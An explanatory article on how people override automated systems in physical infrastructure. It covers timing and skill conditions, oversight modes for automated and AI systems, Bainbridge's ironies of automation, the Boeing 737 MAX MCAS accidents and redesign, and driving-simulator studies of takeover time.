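# Human override of automated systems in physical infrastructure

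## What a human override is and what it needs in order to work

A human override is an action by which a person stops, corrects or replaces what an automated system is doing. For example, a driver overrides cruise control by braking, and a control-room operator overrides a computer by closing a valve it has opened. Overrides matter most in physical infrastructure, such as power grids, aircraft, cars, pipelines and water plants, where computers now do much of the moment-to-moment control and people step in mainly when something goes wrong. A stop button works as an override only if someone knows when to press it and pressing it changes what the machinery does.

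### Loops, actuators and protection

A cyber-physical system is one in which computers sense and act on a physical process. In a modern lift, for example, a computer reads the position of the car and drives the motor that moves it. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run industrial equipment, such as the controllers that run the pumps at a town's waterworks. The term excludes office computing, such as the waterworks' billing computers.

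Most of this equipment works through control loops. In a kitchen oven, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the setting on the dial and switches the heating element on or off, and the sensor measures again. The part that moves or switches something is called the actuator, such as the electric valve that lets water into a washing machine or a breaker in a substation. Industrial loops have cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute.

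A person can intervene in a control loop at more than one point. An operator can turn a valve by hand without relying on the controller, but needs the controller to carry out a new target value typed into a screen. NIST reserves the term "manual mode" for when people control the system completely.

A protection system is automatic equipment that disconnects a machine or line when a measured value passes a set limit. The circuit breaker in a household fuse box does this when a faulty kettle draws too much current. On a power grid, protective relays do the same for lines and generators. NIST notes that such devices mostly have their own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Refineries and chemical plants often add a safety instrumented system, a separate control system that shuts the plant down when it detects a dangerous condition.

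### Five conditions

An override works only when the person can see the problem, has enough time, has the authority to act, has a physical means of controlling the actuator, and still has the skill to do so. For example, a skilled operator with an hour to spare cannot override a system remotely if the communications line is down.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar checklist. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) deals with crews who must operate equipment by hand, outside the main control room, during a fire. The criteria cover indications, environment, staffing and training, communications, equipment and procedures.

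Operators have difficulty seeing a problem when their only view of a process is a screen. NIST lists "loss of view" among the incidents that blocked or delayed information can cause. It also lists false information sent to operators, either to hide an unauthorised change or to provoke them into a harmful action, in which case the override causes the damage. Automation can also hide trouble without an attacker. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a controller compensates for a developing fault, so the trend may stay invisible until it is beyond control. If a tank's inlet valve leaks, the controller opens the outlet wider, and the level looks normal until the outlet can open no further.

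Authority to override requires both the organisation's permission to act and software that gives the person's command priority over its own. The pilots of China Airlines Flight 140 tried to continue a landing after the aircraft's go-around mode, which aborts a landing, had come on. In that mode their manual inputs did not override the autopilot, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Engineers later reprogrammed the autopilot so that a manual override would always take effect. People can also have the means to override without the organisation's permission. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

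The physical means of override has to keep working during the fault that makes it necessary. *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a failure in equipment that captures fuel vapour while a terminal fills tankers and ships. The ordinary control system failed and held open the inlet and outlet valves for a liquid absorbent. The overfill protection depended on the same control system, so it failed too. Absorbent ran from the storage tank through the unit and into the open, creating a risk of fire and explosion. The supply and return lines had no independent shut-off valves that could be closed remotely, so an operator in the control room would have had no separate valve to close, even if they had understood the fault immediately.

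The 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant exposed a similar weakness. NRC investigators found too little separation between the cables of redundant safety equipment, and the fire damaged control, instrumentation and power cables that the back-ups also needed. Plant designers traditionally kept safety instrumented systems physically apart from the ordinary controls for this sort of reason. Some newer products combine the two, which makes it easier to pass information between them but reduces that separation.

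Skill is the condition most likely to lapse unnoticed. An inspector can find a missing valve, but if an operator has forgotten how to steady an unstable process, it doesn't show until they have to take over.

### The timing condition

The condition on time is an inequality:

**time needed < time available**

The time available for an override runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the last moment when someone can still prevent the harm. The time needed is how long a person takes to notice, understand, decide and act, plus how long the equipment takes to respond.

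Take an invented case. A storage tank is overfilling and will overflow 30 minutes after the first abnormal reading. The operator takes 5 minutes to notice, 5 to decide and 25 to drive to a hand valve, which closes at once. Time needed is 5 + 5 + 25 = 35 minutes, so the tank has already been overflowing for five minutes when the operator gets there. Several changes to the arrangement are possible, and they do not help equally:

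| Arrangement | Time needed | Time available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 35 min | 30 min | Fails by 5 min |
| Instant alarm, so noticing takes no time | 30 min | 30 min | Fails, with nothing to spare |
| Operator 18 minutes from the valve | 28 min | 30 min | Works, 2 min to spare |
| Operator 10 minutes from the valve | 20 min | 30 min | Works, 10 min to spare |
| Larger tank | 35 min | 45 min | Works, 10 min to spare |

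Even with a perfect alarm, this override would be too late, because the drive takes most of the time. With the larger tank it would work in time, even with the same operator and computer. A motorised valve operated from the control room would remove the need to drive, provided that the link to the valve still worked during the fault.

An operator 18 minutes away satisfies the inequality, but a locked gate would use up the two spare minutes. NRC separates feasible from reliable actions for this reason. A crew shows that an action is feasible by completing it within the available time in a timed demonstration. To be reliable, the action must also succeed dependably with different crews and under varying conditions. NRC wants an allowance for what a demonstration cannot reproduce, including smoke, radiation, noise, faulty instruments and stress, and enough spare time for people to recover from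 an initial mistake.

Nuclear analysts divide the clock more finely. The method in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* starts with the whole window from the reactor's automatic shutdown to the undesired outcome. Within it, the method separates the delay before a cue appears, the time to diagnose the problem and form a response, and the time to carry the response out. The delay matters because no amount of competence can recover it. A crew that needs ten minutes will fail if the first cue appears nine minutes before the end. (For cars, researchers measure the human share of the time in driving simulators.)

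Bainbridge argued that a process that can fail within a few seconds and without useful warning needs a reliable automatic response rather than a human one, whatever the investment. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. With somewhat slower failures, operators may be able to "buy time" through responses that they have practised until they are automatic. If the response takes more separate actions than a person can complete in time, the designer has to automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator.

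### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

The timing condition applies differently depending on whether a person approves an action before the machine takes it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) divides the oversight of AI in critical infrastructure into four modes.

With the human out of the loop, the system acts without routine human participation, within safety limits its designers set beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen's example is balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, which people are too slow to do. With the human on the loop, the system still acts by itself, but a supervisor watches and can interrupt it, override it or take back control. They assign this mode to predictive maintenance and steady operation. With the human in the loop, the system cannot proceed until a person approves, which they recommend for decisions with serious consequences,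 such as how to restore service after a failure. In their remaining mode, human in command, people direct strategy by setting the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds within which the AI works. They assign it to crises such as large infrastructure failures, where someone has to answer politically and legally for the trade-offs.

If the person does nothing, an automated system with a human on the loop goes ahead with its action, while one with a human in the loop waits for approval. A supervisor on the loop therefore has to intervene in time to prevent a mistake. With a human in the loop, the physical process may continue while the system waits. If a computer needs approval to close the inlet valve of a filling tank, for example, the water keeps rising until someone approves the request. Requiring approval therefore protects people only where a delay is harmless, or at least less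 harmful than a wrong action.

Sharma and Pursiainen treat the modes as ideal types and expect one installation to switch between them or run several at once. They derive the scheme from earlier literature and technical standards and do not test how well people perform in each mode, so the pairing of modes with tasks is a proposal. European law on high-risk AI also allows full automation, as long as people can oversee the system.

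Some systems without a human in the loop have a good record. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites London's Docklands Light Railway, where physical barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. The surroundings are much less orderly for vehicles on open roads and robots that share a factory floor with workers. McDermid and colleagues accept that such machines will sometimes meet conditions their designers didn't plan for, and they require designers to keep the machines safe there too when handing control back to a person would be impracticable or unethical. Stopping is the obvious candidate for a safe response.

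### Why stopping can be unsafe and undoing impossible

A programmer who releases a bad update can usually undo it by restoring the previous version. Restoring a pump controller's old settings may stop the pump, but it does not remove oil that has already spilled into a river. Heat, pressure and motion also continue while someone restores the settings. This difference does not always hold, since nobody can recall leaked data and an operator can often reclose a breaker without lasting harm. NIST warns that even a reboot, a routine fix in office computing, may be unacceptable in operational technology. Many industrial processes run continuously, and their owners often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Some of the equipment is also remote and takes considerable effort to reach.

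Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Her counterexample was an aircraft in flight, which cannot be shut down safely until it lands, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable.

On a grid, generation has to match demand from moment to moment, so taking one generator offline can endanger the rest of the grid, though it might well be the cautious choice for that generator. NIST describes a scenario in which a disrupted microwave link leaves a control centre unable to monitor and control its equipment. A large generating unit goes offline as a result, and a substation loses power. The imbalance sets off cascading failures that black out a wide area and may affect refineries, water treatment and pipelines.

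A car on a motorway has a similar problem. If it stops in a live lane, the traffic behind can run into it. The hard shoulder or the next exit is safer, but the car has to keep sensing and steering to get there. Even a nuclear reactor, which can shut down in place, continues to give off heat afterwards, and the manual actions in the NRC criteria serve largely to keep a plant in a safe shutdown condition.

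An emergency-stop button works for a lathe because a stopped lathe is safe. Overriding the automation in an aircraft or a power grid often requires people to run the system by hand. The ability to do this when the automation is off, broken or under attack is called manual fallback. NIST recommends that designers provide for it in steps, from full automation to an emergency mode with more operator involvement, then to manual operation with no automation. NIST calls this graceful degradation. Bainbridge used the same phrase in warning that a gradual decline in a machine's performance is hard to monitor, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Designers can follow both recommendations by making each step down unmistakable to the operator.

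### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's central argument is that running a system by hand takes far more skill than pressing a stop button, and that people in automated plants get little practice at it. She wrote that designers may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, and they leave operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

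Taking over is hard partly because operators lose skill and knowledge they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with as few actions as possible, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, a once-experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which requires more skill than average. They acquire knowledge of the plant only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

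An operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In an automated plant, an operator called in suddenly by an alarm has to act on minimal information or spend time catching up, so automation adds to the time needed.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend the on-the-loop mode for stable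 systems, but these systems give a supervisor the least reason to pay attention.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, giving them simulator practice. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

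The paper is a short review of other people's research. In one set of studies, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported deeper planning during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think, but shallower planning in abnormal environmental conditions. Automation can therefore help a person deal with an emergency, depending on which part of the work it takes away.

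Later writers have returned to the ironies repeatedly. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent domains to look for ironies that persist. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to the human factors profession, which designs work for people. It argues that the profession tends to treat variation in human performance as a liability, although few of its usual remedies, such as training, procedures and automation, would work unless people adapted them to circumstances. Bainbridge had noticed a narrower version of this in control rooms. Employers train operators to follow written procedures, but then count on them to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack, because procedures cannot cover every possibility.

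## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override the pilots could not use

Boeing relied on pilots to handle one kind of automation fault in the 737 MAX, an airliner it began delivering in 2017. The fault brought down Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots could pull back on the control column, reverse the movement with electric switches, or cut power to the motor that MCAS controlled and turn a wheel by hand. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely by using the wheel.

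### How MCAS worked

The horizontal stabiliser is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. On the 737 the whole stabiliser pivots, and it has hinged panels called elevators on its rear edge. Pilots move the elevators with the control column to raise or lower the nose immediately. They trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without anyone pulling or pushing the column. An electric motor turns the stabiliser when commanded by switches on the pilots' control wheels or by automatic systems. The cockpit indicator shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17.

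The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) traces the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the size and placement of the MAX's engines. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, but with the new engines, the nose tended to pitch up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS countered the tendency by trimming the nose down, so that a pilot had to pull harder to raise it further.

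KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Flight 610, sets out how the original software worked:

1. A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack. The aircraft has two flight control computers, but only one of them runs MCAS on any given flight, and it uses only the vane on its own side. The computers swap roles from flight to flight.
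2. With the autopilot off and the wing flaps up, MCAS comes on when the measured angle passes a threshold. It runs the trim motor nose-down by an amount that depends on the angle and the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound).
3. Once the measured angle falls far enough, MCAS returns the stabiliser to where it started.
4. If a pilot presses the trim switches, the stabiliser stops or reverses, and MCAS resets after five seconds.
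5. If the measured angle stays high for more than five seconds after the reset, MCAS trims nose-down again.

The cycle ends by itself if the vane works correctly, because lowering the nose reduces the angle. If the vane reads far too high, the measured angle stays above the threshold whatever the aircraft does, so every correction by the pilot leads to another nose-down push. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back to neutral each time. If they stopped short, the next push started with the stabilizer already trimmed partly nose-down.

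MCAS also required Boeing to weaken an older override. On all 737s, pulling the column back interrupts nose-down movement of the stabiliser, so a pilot who reacts by pulling doesn't have to work out the cause first. But MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot was pulling. Boeing therefore modified the column switches so that pulling did not stop the stabiliser while MCAS was active.

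The system's authority, or how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation, grew during development. The maximum was 0.6 degrees when Boeing assessed the hazards in late 2012. In March 2016, Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall, and left it at about 0.65 degrees at high Mach numbers. From a trim position of 5 units, two full activations without any correction would move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

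### The crew that recovered

The Lion Air aircraft had shown faulty speed and altitude readings on the captain's side for several days. On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but the replacement read about 21 degrees wrong. Investigators later visited the Florida workshop that had repaired the replacement and showed that one wrong switch setting on a test instrument could introduce this kind of error, which the workshop's tests would not catch. The installation test in the maintenance manual should have caught it. When investigators ran that test on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees, the error was obvious.

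On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from take-off to landing. The automatic trim kept pushing the nose down, and the pilots kept trimming it back up. At about 10,000 feet they used the cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor. They reconnected it at about 17,000 feet, but the system began pushing the nose down again, so they disconnected it a second time. From then on the flight recorder shows the trim position changing without any electric command, which means the pilots were turning the trim wheels beside their seats by hand.

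The pilots reported some of the faults after landing but did not mention that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the cut-out switches. The aircraft also lacked a warning that the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. Boeing had meant the warning to be standard, but the software displayed it only for airlines that bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20 per cent did. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. Pilots did not have to act on the warning, so its absence may have made little difference in the air. Its absence mattered more to maintenance, since KNKT concluded that only the repair tasks for that warning would have fixed the fault.

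### Lion Air 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 23:20:40 UTC (6.20 the next morning local time) with 189 people on board. The stick shaker was already running, and the two pilots' displays soon disagreed about speed and altitude. The captain was flying. At 23:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and automatic trim ran nose-down for about ten seconds, from 6.1 units to 3.8. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain trimmed nose-up and called for the flaps again. Extending them kept MCAS off, because it works only with the flaps up, but he had no way of knowing this because neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. At 23:25:27 the flaps were up again, and MCAS came on at once. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of retracting them.

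For the next five minutes, MCAS ran for a few seconds at a time and the captain reversed it with the switches, mostly bringing the trim back above 5 units. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs by the pilots between the time the flaps came up and the end of the recording.

The first officer was busy with the false airspeed readings. At 23:21:37 the captain asked for the actions that pilots memorise for unreliable airspeed. The first officer looked for the checklist, reported at 23:24:31 that he couldn't find it, and began reading it aloud at 23:25:17. Five minutes later he was still working out speeds. Controllers kept issuing new headings in the meantime. The checklist did not cover the stabiliser, and neither pilot recognised that the stabiliser was running away.

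At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. In the exchange KNKT printed, he did not mention the corrections he had been making. The first officer's corrections were much shorter:

| Time (UTC) | Trim command | Trim position afterwards | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic, nose-down, 8 s | 3.4 units (from 5.4) | – |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose-up, 1 s | 3.5 | – |
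| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose-down, about 3 s, then first officer, nose-up, 1 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose-up, 4 s | 3.4 | – |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose-down, 8 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose-up, 2 s | 1.3 | – |
| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose-down, 4 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The table shows 23 seconds of automatic nose-down trim and 8 seconds of corrections by the first officer. He was also pulling hard on the control column. For comparison, the airworthiness rules for normal handling tests allow a pull of at most 75 pounds with both hands for a short time, and 10 pounds for longer. At 23:31:46 he trimmed up for two more seconds, but the aircraft was already descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The recording ended at 23:31:54, and everyone on board died.

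The crew had more than nine minutes between the first large push and the crash. For most of that time, using the cut-out switches would probably have saved them, as it had saved the aircraft the evening before. But the time available depended on how far the stabiliser was out of trim, and once the crew's corrections became too short, they had less than a minute left.

### Ethiopian 302 and the trim wheel

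After the first crash, Boeing sent operators a bulletin and the FAA issued an emergency directive. Both referred pilots to the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to move the cut-out switches and then trim by hand. The crew of Ethiopian 302 tried this procedure without success.

The flight left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed about six minutes later, killing all 157 people on board. EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019), from the Ethiopian investigators, gives the time of the accident as 05:44 UTC. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, MCAS activated four times and the crew left the engines at take-off thrust. They disconnected the trim motor, but MCAS had already moved the stabiliser well towards nose-down, and they could not turn the trim wheel to bring it back. They reconnected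 the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. By the end, neither the control column nor the electric trim could overcome it.

The wheel was hard to turn because of the air. It moves the stabiliser through a mechanical linkage, so the person turning it works against the air load on the tail. For a given position of the tail surfaces, that load grows with the square of the airspeed:

**load ∝ ½ × air density × speed²**

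If an aircraft accelerates from 250 to 350 knots at the same height, the aerodynamic load on the stabiliser almost doubles, because it rises with the square of the speed. Pulling back on the column raises the elevators, which adds to that load and makes the trim wheel harder to turn. Pilots could make the wheel easier to turn by easing their pull, but the nose would then drop, and a crew close to the ground has no height to lose. Slowing down would also help, but with the engines at take-off thrust the aircraft speeds up.

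The trim wheel still worked as an override for the earlier Lion Air crew because they had spent several minutes trimming up electrically before they disconnected the motor. The procedure works best in that order because the cut-out switches disconnect the pilots' own electric trim, their strongest means of bringing the stabiliser back, along with MCAS. The safer sequence is to hold the trim switches until the column feels light and then cut the power within about five seconds, before MCAS can start again. To do this, a crew needs to understand that MCAS will keep pushing the nose down and that the wheel may be too heavy for them to undo this by hand.

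### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Before an aircraft type enters service, its manufacturer rates how serious each possible failure would be. On the FAA's scale, as KNKT describes it, a catastrophic failure prevents continued safe flight and landing, and its likelihood must not exceed one in a billion. A "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and the limit is one in ten million. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as major, so its permitted likelihood was a hundred times that of a catastrophic failure.

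The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls without unusual strength, immediately trim away the force, and follow memorised procedures if the problem continued. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed FAA guidance in expecting a response within three seconds. The first large push on Flight 610 moved the stabiliser 2.3 units in about ten seconds. Stopping it after three seconds would have limited the change to about 0.7 units.

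Boeing checked its rating with pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as a false activation would but did not simulate the faulty vane behind it, so the test pilots did not get the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings that a real crew would. After Boeing increased the system's authority in 2016, it had pilots try the full nose-down movement at low Mach numbers, and they rated it as minor. For high Mach numbers, Boeing relied on the earlier tests because the limit there had barely changed. In all these assessments, pilots could recover with the elevators alone.

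KNKT's own trials in Boeing's engineering simulator in December 2018 partly support Boeing. The aircraft stayed controllable as long as the pilots countered MCAS with the trim switches, and the runaway stabiliser procedure solved the problem. But when the pilots made only short corrections, the trim error built up until they could no longer hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full activations with no correction, one participant found the column "too heavy". The team also struggled to complete the airspeed checklist during repeated activations, and the recreated radio calls distracted them.

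In one trial, MCAS did not activate because the error was on the right vane while the left computer was in charge.

MCAS also behaved in ways that made it harder to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway, but on Flight 610 the movement stopped whenever the captain pressed his trim switches. Pilots were used to seeing the trim wheel turn by itself, because an older function on the 737 moves the trim automatically in ordinary flight. KNKT's team found that a normal MCAS activation looked much like this function.

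In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) made seven recommendations to the FAA in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. The NTSB was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. It also criticised FAA guidance for allowing such assumptions without clear direction on how several simultaneous alerts affect a crew. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions behind the certification and what these crews experienced. KNKT, as quoted by AirlineRatings, also called the assumptions incorrect once MCAS activated repeatedly.

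An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), asked why the FAA had not caught this. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to judge Boeing's proposals properly. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the delegated work. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports that the panel made 12 recommendations, including paying more attention to how pilots handle growing automation.

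Boeing's assumptions had some basis, since they followed official guidance and one of the three crews did recover. But that crew took far longer than three seconds to settle on the cut-out switches. Because the design needed a prompt and complete correction every time, it left little room for an ordinary crew to be slow.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

In its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), published almost four years after the crash, EAIB attributed the accident to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS following a false angle-of-attack reading. It called the activation "unrecoverable", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Flightradar24 notes that the probable cause statement includes no other factor.

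American and French investigators objected to the Ethiopian report. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments itself because the report had left them out. It argued that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance, and the NTSB (2023) later disputed several findings. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, published a separate statement, *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). Key.Aero reports that both agencies questioned the findings and proposed changes to the text.

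The main question is whether the crew could have kept the override usable. They tried the official remedy within minutes of take-off, during a false stall warning, and it did not work, which supports the Ethiopian view. But the engines stayed at take-off thrust, and the resulting speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. The crew would have had a much better chance if they had reduced thrust and trimmed further up before cutting power to the trim motor. The aircraft was therefore less clearly unrecoverable in the first minutes of the flight than in its last seconds.

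The NTSB's objection is consistent with its criticism of Boeing, because human performance covers training, workload and the design of warnings as well as pilots' mistakes. If an investigation doesn't explain why a trained crew left the thrust up or stopped trimming too soon, designers can't learn what to change. The Ethiopian report was right to put MCAS at the centre, but naming it as the whole cause leaves the crew's actions unexplained.

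### The redesign

Aviation authorities grounded the MAX for about 20 months while Boeing changed the software. The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single angle-of-attack sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues to resolve. Boeing had described its solution in October 2019, when KNKT published its report.

MCAS now activates only if both vanes agree. If they disagree, two sensors are not enough to identify the wrong one, so MCAS stays off. That is acceptable because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, whereas a false activation can destroy it. If a false reading gets through anyway, MCAS activates only once, so the pilot's correction lasts. MCAS can no longer push the nose down again after each short correction until the aircraft dives.

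Boeing also limited the system's authority so that a pilot can always overcome it with the control column. This restores much of the control pilots lost when Boeing stopped the column from interrupting nose-down trim. A pilot can now hold the nose up by pulling back, without knowing what MCAS is, finding the right checklist or reaching for the cut-out switches. Boeing updated the manuals and training too, so crews should now know about the system. The trim wheel is still as hard to turn at high speed, but a crew is much less likely to need it with the stabiliser far out of trim.

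## Driving-simulator experiments: how long people take to regain control

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX allowed pilots about three seconds to respond when MCAS pushed the nose down. Researchers have measured the equivalent delay, mostly in driving simulators, for drivers whose cars hand control back to them. On average, drivers brake or steer about 2.7 seconds after the warning, slightly less time than Boeing allowed. In one much-copied experiment, however, these drivers braked and swerved far harder than people who had been driving all along, and most did not check their blind spot, so they were controlling the car before they knew what was around it.

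SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3 the driver may do something else, such as read, until the car issues a takeover request. The time budget runs from that request until the car reaches a hazard or can no longer drive itself. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. In the timing inequality, the time budget is the time available, and takeover time is only part of the time needed, because the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre.

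### The standard experiment

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a full-size car on a moving platform, surrounded by a screen. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h along a three-lane motorway. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and that they did not need to watch it unless it sounded a warning. For about 14 minutes on average, the drivers worked on and off at a visually demanding task on a tablet, either in their hands or in the centre console.

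The car in front hid a crash ahead in the drivers' lane. It swerved just as the warning sounded, leaving half the drivers five seconds from the crash and the other half seven, or 167 and 233 metres at 120 km/h. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had kept clear. A second group drove the same road manually and got no warning.

The researchers counted a driver's action as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved 10 per cent of its travel. They also scored how well each person drove afterwards, including mirror checks, glances over the shoulder and the peak acceleration of the car. Braking and steering share the limited grip of the tyres, so the researchers combined the two:

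**total acceleration = √(sideways acceleration² + forward or backward acceleration²)**

The closer this total gets to the limit of the tyres' grip, the closer the car is to sliding.

| Average result | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
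| Peak acceleration of manual drivers | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over began to act one to one and a half seconds later than those given five, and used the rest of the extra time for the manoeuvre. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Many drivers in both groups used the side mirror, but only a minority looked over their shoulder, so a takeover that succeeded could have ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot.

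After exclusions, Gold and colleagues analysed only 28 automated drivers and 13 manual drivers, and just five of the manual drivers were in the five-second condition. The automated drivers' accelerations were significantly higher than the manual drivers' at both time budgets, but the difference between the five-second and seven-second automated groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that automation worsened driving than that two extra seconds improved it. Haste doesn't fully explain the difference between automated and manual drivers. The automated drivers with a seven-second budget had more time left for the manoeuvre than the manual drivers with five seconds, but their peak acceleration was about twice as high.

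An experiment summarised by iMotions, a company that sells research software, had more favourable results for short warnings. Drivers were watching a video when the car handed back control. Few of those given two seconds' warning got past the hazard safely, but most of those given five or eight seconds did. Getting past the hazard is a lower standard than the one Gold and colleagues applied, since a driver can avoid hitting a wreck and still endanger the cars behind.

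### What lengthens or shortens the time

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45.

To find out what causes the variation, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study, where only one thing differed:

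| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
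| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Having more time is one of the largest causes of delay. In one study, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took over after 19.8 seconds on average. In another, drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign did so in 0.87 seconds. The drivers with the countdown could have acted sooner, but people check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking over when they have time. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a short takeover time, and recommend longer-range sensors to give drivers more time.

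Holding a device adds a different kind of delay, because the driver has to put it down before doing anything else. The paper recommends banning handheld tasks wherever an urgent takeover is possible, and suggests a mounted display instead. Its paired comparisons showed no clear effect of age, perhaps because older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution.

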